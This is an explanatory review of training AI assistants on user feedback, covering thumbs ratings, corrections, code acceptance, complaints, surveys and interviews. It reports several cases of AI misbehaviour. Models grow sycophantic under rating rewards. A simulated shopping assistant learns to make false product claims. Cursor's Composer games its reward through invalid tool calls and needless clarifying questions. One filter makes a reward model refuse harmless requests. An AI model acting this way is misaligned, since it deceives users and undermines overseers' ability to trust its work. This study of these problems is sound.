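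OpenAI's April 2025 update showed that a model can become more flattering when thumbs ratings are one of its rewards, although other changes may have contributed. Neither case shows that a released assistant has learned to single out susceptible users, the most worrying result in the simulations.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with a user's false belief gets the same reward, and every response that corrects it gets another. If $\Delta$ is the agreeing response's advantage and $\beta$ is how strongly training pursues reward, then

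$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting them. Training raises that rate to about 40% with $\beta = 1$ and about 65% with $\beta = 2$. If correcting earned 1 point more, training with $\beta = 1$ would lower the rate to about 8%. A small bias in people's ratings can therefore have a large effect on a model, but it increases agreement with false beliefs only if the ratings favour such agreement.

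*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured that bias in three collections of human choices between responses. The measure was how often people preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid crowdworkers and 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries.

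Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. The two collections also contain different questions and answers, which may explain part of the gap. But someone who presses thumbs-up in their own conversation is in a position closer to an Arena voter's than a paid annotator's, so I expect thumbs data on moral questions to share the Arena voters' bias.

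Dropping thumbs as a reward wouldn't eliminate sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with AI judges in place of human raters. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when they told the judges to emphasise values such as supportiveness than when they told the judges to play those values down. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without further training.

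### Attempts to fix the problem

Meta's later work on chatbot characters used thumbs more cautiously. Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery was common. Instead, they used predicted thumbs-up as one of several scores to choose responses for the training data. Their main reward came from trained annotators.

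Meta also learned from a failed release, V12. A reward model scored V12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on those from internal testers. When Meta tested V12 on users, engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to exploit the reward.

This makes training harder to game, but Meta still judged success by engagement, so a version that kept people chatting through flattery could pass the same checks.

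Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with the user. They calculate the smallest change to training that would prevent sycophancy from increasing. A developer would need to recognise when the user is wrong, because otherwise the penalty would also discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right.

Another approach is to ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. The score was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked a required feature, and up to 1 if the purchase was suitable, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

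When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but pushed their average score below zero. The assistant learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. When customers rated it after learning more about what they had bought, training raised both satisfaction and the score. Liang and colleagues also report that their method improved both in an online study with real people.

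The later ratings were quick to collect because they came from simulated outcomes. A developer that wanted ratings based on real outcomes would have to wait for the television to arrive. Outcomes are also much harder to simulate for advice about a marriage than for a purchase with a list of required features.

### When ratings are worth using

The best argument for ratings is that users know things that annotators don't. An annotator can judge whether a spreadsheet formula looks right, but the user can see whether it works in their spreadsheet. Han and colleagues argue more broadly that expert annotators follow a company's guidelines, and that their priorities may differ from users' priorities.

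Random disagreement among raters tends to average out, so it isn't a serious obstacle. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of responses. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on a randomly chosen annotator's verdict for each pair. On new pairs where all three annotators agreed, both models were right about 71% of the time. But collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that many users share, such as a liking for flattery.

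A thumbs-up rates a single response rather than comparing two, but this also makes little difference. Han and colleagues tested this on an existing set of human choices by keeping only one response from each pair and labelling it good or bad. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs.

Ratings should be most reliable when users can check the answer, but only if they check before they rate. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, anyone could have checked the television's resolution after buying it, but the immediate ratings were misleading because customers gave them too early. Similarly, a programmer may press thumbs-up because code looks elegant, then find that it crashes.

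So a coding assistant could ask for a rating after the user has run the code, and a travel assistant could ask after the airline has confirmed the booking. I expect such ratings to improve training, but the evidence so far comes mainly from simulations. Researchers could test this directly by training two versions of a coding assistant, one on ratings given before users ran the code and one on ratings given afterwards, and comparing how often their code worked. Even the later ratings would miss some errors, such as a security flaw that the user never notices.

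Developers can also use thumbs to detect faults without training on them. If the share of thumbs-down on spreadsheet questions jumps from 2% to 5% the day after an update, something has probably broken, because unwelcome truths and proper refusals probably didn't become that much more common overnight. A fall is harder to interpret, since the assistant may have become more accurate or more flattering.

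## Corrections, rephrasing and abandonment inside a conversation

A user who never rates an answer may still reply to it, and the reply often shows what was wrong. Someone who writes "no, in pounds, not dollars" tells the developer more than a thumbs-down would. Researchers call this implicit feedback because users give it while using the product, without being asked.

### From message to label

Developers usually collect this feedback by having a second language model, the classifier, read each conversation and label every new message by what it implies about the previous answer. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to write a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler, and it does. She might then do any of the following.

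| What she does next | Label | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "It broke in October, not November" | Correction | Whether the assistant got the date wrong or she did |
| Sends the same request again, adding "firmer" | Repeated request | Whether the letter was weak or she has become angrier |
| Writes "Thanks, that's great" | Thanks | Whether the letter gets the law right |
| Asks about a parking fine | New topic | Whether she used the letter |
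| Closes the window | None | Whether she sent the letter or gave up |

A developer can then train a reward model to predict the label from the answer, much as with thumbs data. If the user corrected the answer, the developer can also have a model rewrite it to address the complaint, and train on the new version.

The labels depend heavily on the classifier's instructions. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), the instructions count a request repeated with a small edit as criticism. In their example, a user asks for an email apologising for missing a meeting because of traffic, then asks for the same email with a car accident as the reason. That user may have disliked the first email, or may just have decided to give a different reason.

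### How often users give feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-chat-1M, from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. They read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for something that was missing.

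In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback. In the LMSYS sample, 43 of 74 did, though those conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. Feedback was more common later in the conversations, and little of it was praise.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for WildChat. A language model classified 10,000 follow-up messages and found no explicit feedback in about 82% of them, negative feedback in 17% and praise in 1%. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a third count, which found feedback in only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

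Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as negative feedback, though Liu and colleagues' sample was also small. They include "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which a stricter classifier might label as an ordinary next request. A company that reports how often its users complain should therefore publish its labelling rules too.

Classifiers also make mistakes. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations, it found 36% of the feedback they had marked, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback according to their labels. Larger models may do better. Peng and colleagues checked 200 of their classifier's labels by hand and found most of the positive and negative labels correct.

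Praise is rare in all these studies, and some of it is misplaced. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused.

### When training on corrections helps

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a complaint's content is useful for training. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers for 20,000 conversations in which a user had given negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models in those conversations. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in the other they also included the old answer and the complaint. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers.

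The models were tested on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 longer, harder questions from real users in WildBench. The table gives Vicuna's scores after training on WildChat.

| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, labelled as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 28.7 |
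| Criticised answers, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best score on MT-Bench's short questions and the worst on WildBench's hard ones. Across both models and both collections, it raised the MT-Bench score in three of four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. The training method makes this likely, because the model learns to produce the corrected answer from the original request alone. If the tenant complains that her letter is rude, a politer letter is a better answer to her original request. But if she says it should mention her baby, the new letter includes a fact that wasn't in that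 request, and training on it teaches the model to invent details.

Another of their tests fits this explanation. A reward model compared the two kinds of rewritten answer from LMSYS, and it preferred the one written using the complaint only 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, but 48% of the time when it was. Developers might therefore do better to train only on corrections of faults that were visible from the original request, and leave out those that add new information.

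### Filtering out unjustified complaints

Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a reward model. They sorted reactions into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and threw out the ambiguous middle level. This left 186,000 examples.

To remove unjustified complaints, they had a language model look for cases where a user had objected to a proper refusal. This step corrected only 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, but on test cases where the assistant should refuse, it raised the share in which the smaller of their two reward models preferred the refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%.

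However, the reward model's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. The filter made the model favour refusals in general, although Peng and colleagues emphasise the improvement. A developer that uses such a filter needs to test the reward model on both kinds of request.

Because praise was scarce, they also counted a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of satisfaction. This carries the same risk as rewarding long sessions, since an assistant can get more follow-ups by ending every answer with a tempting question.

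The reward model did well for its size. The larger version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the correct answer when a wrong one has a more appealing style. The best of eight established reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, the larger version scored 86.0%, well below the best model's 95.1%. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

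Peng and colleagues also used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with an established reward model raised the average to 60.4. The gain came only when their reward model scored new answers during training. Using it to rank answers collected beforehand made almost no difference. Nobody has tested whether users prefer the resulting model.

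In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team used a classifier to record whether a user was unhappy and, separately, whether the complaint was fair. A developer can then keep an unfair complaint as evidence of how the user felt without treating the work as bad. The classifier labelled 535,737 rounds of work by coding agents, which are assistants that carry out programming tasks. Users reacted negatively in 20.0% of rounds and positively in 3.5%.

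The Qwen Team also found that discarding criticised work from the training data can make a model worse. An ordinary model trained on all the work solved an average of 41.8% of tasks across three programming benchmarks. When the team left out the rounds users had criticised, the figure fell to 37.2%, perhaps because most steps in a criticised round are still sound. A method that trained the model away from criticised work and towards praised work raised the score on one of the benchmarks from 54.2% to 59.8%.

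### Polite reactions to failure

Users don't always complain when an assistant fails. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), Kongsilp tested how this silence affects a small language model that keeps learning from its users. Each day the model attempted 30 purchases in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successes, and Kongsilp compared different judges.

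The model initially scored about 13 out of 100 on a set of test purchases. With a judge that had access to the true outcome, it reached about 62 within a week and stayed there. In a year-long test, the model judged its own work after receiving the user's reaction. Its score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge attempts from the user's reactions. An early version scored politeness as approval. It gave the top score to an attempt in which the assistant bought nothing and the simulated user thanked it for trying and left. Three of the five runs with this judge learned from reactions like that on the first night, fell to 3 or below the next day, and never recovered.

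A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Clear approval was so rare that the model had only about two successes a day to learn from, compared with 20 a day under the judge that knew the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

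Across 97 two-week runs, the more failures a model learned from, the worse it ended up (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has stopped buying can produce only failures. The first night is better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs whose judge read reactions, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run never accepted any attempt for the model to learn from.

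The users were simulated and the skill was narrow, since the model mainly learned to complete a purchase rather than to choose better products. One misread thank-you among millions of conversations wouldn't ruin a developer's model, but the errors wouldn't average out if users were routinely polite about a certain kind of failure, just as they wouldn't if users shared a liking for flattery.

### Why people explain so little

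Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when an assistant gets something wrong. They identified four barriers to useful feedback. The assistant loses track of the goal, so people start again rather than correct it. Checking its claims takes effort, so people don't check. People may know what they want but struggle to put it into words. And their feedback is often too brief to help, such as "try again".

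Many users gave up. One said, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting," and described accepting a poor answer and fixing it by hand. Some of the less experienced users hadn't realised they could give feedback.

Restarting also hides the complaint from a classifier that processes one conversation at a time, because the first conversation looks unfinished and the repeated request looks new. A developer could find some of these cases by looking for users who make nearly the same request a few minutes later, but would miss users who take the request to another company's assistant, as some interviewees did.

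The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, an interface that let users highlight and comment on parts of an answer, undo steps, compare versions, and open a panel with model-generated questions about what they wanted changed. Twenty people each completed one writing task with it and another with ChatGPT.

| Users' feedback | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
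| Says specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Is clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Average length, in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clear wording were statistically significant. Participants said that the comments let them point to the exact passage they meant and that the panel drew out details. The study tested all the features together, so it can't show how much each one helped.

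Better feedback didn't make people noticeably happier with the result. They rated their satisfaction with the output 3.91 out of 5 with FeedbackGPT and 3.87 with ChatGPT, and nine of the 20 felt that they still bore the burden of giving the right feedback. Developers might gain more from such an interface than users do, at least until the assistant makes better use of their feedback.

### Accepting, editing and undoing code

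Coding tools can collect feedback without interpreting any text. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trained the model behind Tab on whether programmers accepted its suggestions.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, then

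$$\text{expected reward for showing a suggestion} = 0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore encourages the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

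A programmer may accept code and delete it a minute later, so Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) also counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Microsoft uses these counts to judge A/B tests, while the training reward comes from a language model that grades the suggestions.

Copilot's data also separate suggestions that users dismiss from those they ignore. By contrast, RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends 11 seconds checking a long suggestion would count as rejecting it.

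Even a deliberate dismissal may have little to do with the model. Microsoft found that dismissals per user fell by 22.4% when it stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored, although the model stayed the same.

In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for Composer, its coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). Cursor says it can turn users' responses into rewards and release an updated model every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

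Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. The model began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

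Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. But monitoring, rather than users, caught Composer's excessive questions, through a steep fall in how often it edited code. A user who gets one reasonable-looking question can't tell that the model is asking everyone questions to avoid work.

### When the agent works out of sight

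So far, the user has been able to see the answer or the code, but an agent that books flights or changes a customer's account may do most of its work where the user can't see it. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as its agents work alone for hours, but also "crisper", because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

That depends on whether users can tell if the result is right. Kongsilp also tested the improved judge in a customer-service simulation, where the agent had to change bookings and orders in a database that the customer couldn't see. Customers often thanked the agent sincerely after it used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The judge identified their gratitude correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted for training were failures.

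The larger of two models that learned from these conversations fell from a 23% success rate across all the test tasks to 4% in 30 days. Training on true successes also lowered the overall rate, to 13%, so customers' mistaken thanks can't explain the whole decline. On airline tasks, though, the model trained on true successes reached 35%, while the one trained on customers' reactions fell to 2%.

A better classifier wouldn't help here, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. The developer has to check the database or give customers something they can check, such as a confirmation that names the flight, the price and the card charged. A programmer whose agent has worked overnight could similarly get a list of the files it changed and the tests it ran, including any it switched off.

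Some failures appear only later, when a customer returns a purchase or cancels a booking. Kongsilp suggests learning from such actions because politeness doesn't distort them. But they take time to appear, and a customer may cancel a good booking because they are ill.

Before using thanks as a reward, a developer could check a random sample of thanked tasks against the records. When Kongsilp did this before any training, 20 of the 34 conversations that the judge had labeled successes were failures.

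## Complaint forms, surveys, interviews and public protest

A customer may thank an agent for a booking and learn weeks later that it was wrong. Suppose a man asks an assistant to book a hotel in Portland for his sister's wedding. The wedding is in Oregon, but the assistant picks Portland, Maine. He gives the booking a thumbs-up and discovers the mistake on the day. He then writes to the developer that the assistant chose the wrong city, that he lost $240 and missed the rehearsal dinner, and that the assistant should show the state before taking payment.

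In his message, he describes the fault, its consequence and a remedy. None of the other signals would have revealed the problem, because his rating was positive and he may keep his subscription for the other things the assistant does well. Knowing the consequence also helps the developer decide what to fix first, since a thumbs-down counts the same for a ruined trip as for a clumsy sentence. His remedy may not be the best one (the assistant could have asked which Portland he meant), but it shows what he needed to see before paying.

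People can also complain about things other than responses, such as the price, the use of their data or, as the #keep4o protesters did, the removal of a model without warning. They don't have to be users. A woman whose former partner harasses her with messages written by an assistant has no subscription to cancel or response to rate, but she can write a letter of complaint.

### From a complaint to a changed model

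The man's complaint can change something only if the developer receives it, groups it with similar ones, checks it and acts on it. Ideally, the developer also replies.

Many complaints never arrive. If the only complaint form sits under each response, the man has to find a conversation from weeks ago to use it, and the harassed woman can't use it at all.

Grouping complaints fails when the categories hide the problem. If support staff file the man's message under "refund requests", nobody may notice that 40 other people ended up in the wrong Portland, Springfield or Newcastle. A language model can sort complaints by topic without a fixed list of categories, but somebody still has to decide when a cluster is large enough to matter. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes between demanding a statistical guarantee and looking at what a clustering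 program produces. Its example of the second approach is SCRIBE, a project that clusters recent feedback from clinicians to look for errors that may affect patient safety. That approach seems sensible where one confirmed error justifies a fix, but a claim that an assistant serves one group worse than others needs the statistics.

Checking a complaint is harder for AI than for most products because the same request can produce a different response each time. If the assistant picks the wrong Portland in 2% of attempts, an engineer needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. An engineer who tries five times will probably conclude that the user was mistaken. Staff could check by reading the original conversation, if the developer has kept it and the user allows them to read it.

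The developer then has to choose a remedy. Adding a confirmation screen would fix the hotel problem without retraining. Training the model to ask more questions might also fix it, but could annoy people who have already said which city they mean. Whatever it chooses, the developer can add the case to its pre-release tests so that the fault doesn't return in a later version.

Whether a developer replies to complaints affects whether people report the next fault. The developer can publish a notice of the problem and the change, or write to the people who reported it. Gans and colleagues found that Twitter users were more likely to tweet at an airline again if it had answered their first tweet. The replies may not have caused the later tweets, since airlines may have answered their keenest customers, but it makes sense that someone who hears nothing would stop writing.

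### What ChatGPT's feedback buttons encouraged

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, examined how ChatGPT's early design affected what users told OpenAI. They surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 84.2% had given feedback through the interface. Of all 526, 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 62.9% had compared a regenerated response with the original, and 29.0% had written comments.

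Only 11.2% of those who wrote comments, or about 17 people, remembered any follow-up from OpenAI, though nearly all of them were satisfied with it. Among 78 respondents who hadn't used any of the three options, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that ChatGPT's interface isolated users. Each person had to use ChatGPT before giving feedback, commented alone on a single response, and couldn't revise the comment after learning more. Users who wanted to compare experiences had to go to Reddit, X or OpenAI's forum, and it was unclear whether their posts reached the models' developers.

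They also argue that the design narrowed what people said. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it asked for reports of harmful outputs and new risks, and ran a competition in which people could describe them freely in a form. The interface offered thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a comment box and a few checkboxes. Most survey respondents who wrote comments wanted to improve the system's performance. Of the motives listed in the survey, expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common.

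The first argument is convincing because it follows from how the buttons work. The second is less certain because people who choose to write comments may care more about bugs than about social questions, and the survey had no other interface to compare with ChatGPT's. The respondents were also mostly young, 63.1% were men, and 41.0% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT, so they may have been unusually interested in performance.

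By May 2024, ChatGPT was offering ready-made categories after a thumbs-down instead of an empty box, and it sometimes asked users to choose between two responses. Both changes make feedback easier to process but probably narrow it further. OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked broader questions through surveys and interviews outside ordinary chats. These surveys and interviews address part of the second criticism, but people still respond alone.

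### When customers bother to complain

Gans and colleagues compared complaints about airlines with an independent record of quality. They matched tweets to or about seven US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014 with official records of every domestic flight. They compared airlines in the same city on the same day, so a storm that delayed every airline can't explain the results.

When an airline's delays and cancellations were one standard deviation worse than usual, tweets about the airline rose by 0.078 standard deviations. Tweets mentioning lateness rose twice as much as other tweets, which suggests that people were complaining about the delays, not just tweeting to pass the time while they waited. For the same decline in service, the increase in tweets was about 85% larger in cities where the airline ran 30% to 50% of the flights, and more than twice as large where it ran over half.

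Hirschman saw that market power could affect complaints in two ways. Customers with few alternatives have more reason to complain because they can't easily leave, but the company has less reason to listen because their threat to leave is weak. Gans and colleagues' answer is that a dominant company earns more from each customer and so has more to lose if one does leave. In their model, customers complain in the expectation of a concession, such as a refund or a repair, and leave if they don't get one. The company will grant a concession $B$ as long as

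$$B \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta(1-s)}\,m$$

where $m$ is its profit from the customer in each period before concessions, $s$ is the chance that something goes wrong in a period, and $\delta$ is how much it values the next period relative to this one.

Suppose a subscription earns a company $2 a month and has a fault in one month out of ten, with $\delta = 0.99$. The company would pay up to about $18 to keep the customer. If competition cuts its profit to 50 cents a month, it would pay only about $4.50, and a customer who values the trouble of complaining at $5 won't complain. The argument fails for a complete monopoly, because the company knows that an ignored customer will come back.

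Airlines publicly answered 21.4% of the tweets. As the model predicts, they were more likely to answer people from cities where they ran many of the flights and people who mentioned a frequent-flier programme. An AI company has a similar reason to answer a business with 5,000 paid seats before someone on the free plan, even if the free user has found a more dangerous fault. A developer that wants complaints to improve safety should therefore rank them by how serious the fault is and keep them out of any queue designed to protect revenue.

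It is less clear that complaints make companies better. In slides published by the FTC (2016), the US consumer protection agency, a discussant of the study asked whether voice helps discipline firms at all. The study measures how delays affect complaints, but not whether airlines became more punctual after receiving them.

### Detecting harm to a group

Some faults become visible only across many complaints. A Portuguese speaker who gets a wrong answer about medicine can't know whether the assistant makes such mistakes more often in Portuguese. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a way to detect such patterns from reports as they arrive.

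Their method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If Portuguese speakers are 10% of users but send 30% of the reports of wrong medical answers, something may be wrong. Or they may just report more readily. Suppose the test shows that a group's share of reports is at least $\beta$ times its share of users, and that the group sends at most $b$ times as many reports per harmful event as users in general. Then

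$$\frac{\text{group's rate of harm}}{\text{average rate of harm}} \ge \frac{\beta}{b}$$

With $\beta = 1.5$ and $b = 1.25$, the group suffers harm at least 1.2 times as often as average. The developer has to assume a value for $b$, because it can't tell from the reports how many people stayed silent.

There is also a problem of timing. A developer that checks the numbers every day gives chance many opportunities to produce a false alarm. One of Dai and colleagues' tests deals with this by treating each report as a bet. Each group starts with a score of 1, and each new report multiplies the score by

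$$1+\lambda\,(x-\beta\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the group's share of users, $x$ is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. For Portuguese speakers, with $\beta = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a report from the group multiplies the score by 1.85 and any other report multiplies it by 0.85.

If the group really sends 15% of the reports or fewer, its score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 400 is at most 1 in 400. A developer watching 20 groups can therefore raise an alarm at 400 and keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, however often it looks. If the group sends 30% of the reports, its score will typically reach 400 after about 85 reports. (The actual test adjusts $\lambda$ as reports arrive.)

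Dai and colleagues tried their tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With $\beta = 2$, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later research confirmed that young men were the group most affected. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, while a developer would first have to notice which kind of complaint to test.

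They also simulated complaints from mortgage applicants whom three large US lenders had refused, to find groups whose members were often refused despite having healthy finances. When applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report, the betting test with $\beta = 1.2$ needed 638 reports on average, and the groups it flagged suffered such refusals 1.7 times as often as average. A quicker but less rigorous test sometimes performed badly. With $\beta = 1.6$, and with applicants in poor financial health reporting most, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged were only 1.05 times as likely as average to suffer such refusals.

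An AI developer would have the further difficulty of finding out each group's share of its users. It can count users by language or country, but it usually doesn't know their race or whether they are disabled, and many would object if it tried to guess.

### Asking users directly

All of this relies on people coming forward. A developer can also choose whom to ask, and language models have made long interviews much cheaper.

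Anthropic (2025) tested a version of Claude that interviews people for 10 to 15 minutes. Researchers plan the interviews with Claude, which then asks follow-up questions based on each answer. People and software analyse the transcripts afterwards. Of the 1,250 professionals it interviewed, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or more out of 7.

People can like an interview and still give inaccurate answers. Of those interviewed, 65% described their use of AI mainly as collaboration, and 35% as handing tasks over. In Anthropic's data on actual conversations with Claude, the figures were 47% and 49%. The gap doesn't prove that anyone misremembered, because the two sets of people were different and some may have reworked Claude's output after the chat ended. But it does mean that a developer shouldn't use interviews to measure behaviour it can observe directly. Anthropic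 can now compare interview answers with actual use more closely, since its privacy notice allows it to combine the answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude.

Interviews are better for learning why people want something and what they think of it afterwards. In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to a second round of interviews, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that many began by talking about productivity but gave a different reason when the interviewer asked what greater productivity would make possible. A worker in Colombia said being more efficient had allowed them to cook with their mother.

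Some respondents made the kind of considered judgement that ratings miss. One American said that Claude had reinforced their mistaken view of their family's problems and "should have been more critical of me". A South Korean user regretted confiding in Claude during a strained friendship instead of talking to the friend, whose friendship they then lost. Both may have been happy with the conversations at the time.

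The interviews also turned up complaints that seem to conflict. About 11.7% of people worried that AI was too restricted, and 10.8% that it was too agreeable. Only the details of the complaints show that these are separate faults, which a developer could address together by refusing fewer harmless requests and disagreeing with users more often. Jobs and the economy were a concern for 22.3%, and human autonomy for 21.9%, which gives some support to Cooper and Zafiroglu's view that feedback buttons leave out wider concerns. However, the question was about AI in general, so it invited such answers.

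The people interviewed were active Claude users who had found enough value to stay, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. Anthropic (2026) later published a survey that also reached people who don't use AI. For that survey, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and weighted their answers to match the population. Of those who didn't use AI, 70% worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day, so a company that listened only to its users would underestimate how common this worry is. Only 15% of all respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

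OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. It had already run pilot studies of about the same size, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

### What the surveys and interviews changed

OpenAI's survey had the most direct result. It found that people largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. But changing a written rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, so OpenAI would also need to test the model's behaviour before and after the change. The survey also started from rules that OpenAI had written. Cooper and Zafiroglu had objected that earlier exercises of this kind let the public comment on what models say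 but not on what companies should build them for.

Anthropic doesn't link the 80,508 interviews to any specific change in Claude. It writes that they reinforced work already under way, and that it would use its next interview study to examine whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time. Such a study would be valuable because it would collect considered judgements from the same people more than once. After the survey of Americans, Anthropic mentioned policy proposals "relevant to these findings", which is weaker than saying the survey had influenced them.

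A study of conversations had a clearer effect on the model. Anthropic examined how people ask Claude for personal guidance and used what it learned to create training data for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, though other differences between the models may have contributed. Conversations contain the responses that need to change, whereas someone who says in an interview that AI is too agreeable may not remember an example. A developer could use interviews to decide what to look for, then search conversations for cases to train on.

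### Regulators and public protest

A complaint to a regulator can reach someone with the power to demand an answer. A regulator that receives complaints about several companies may also notice a fault they share. Dai and colleagues note that reporting systems already exist for consumer finance, medical devices and vaccines, and that vaccine reports can lead to new medical guidelines. The EU's AI Act also provides for individuals to report harms.

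Counts of such complaints are as hard to interpret as counts of tweets. Gans and colleagues describe a study by Beard, Macher and Mayo of complaints to the US communications regulator about telephone companies. More competitive markets had fewer complaints, even after the researchers accounted for perceived quality. Some unhappy customers in those markets may have switched companies instead of complaining.

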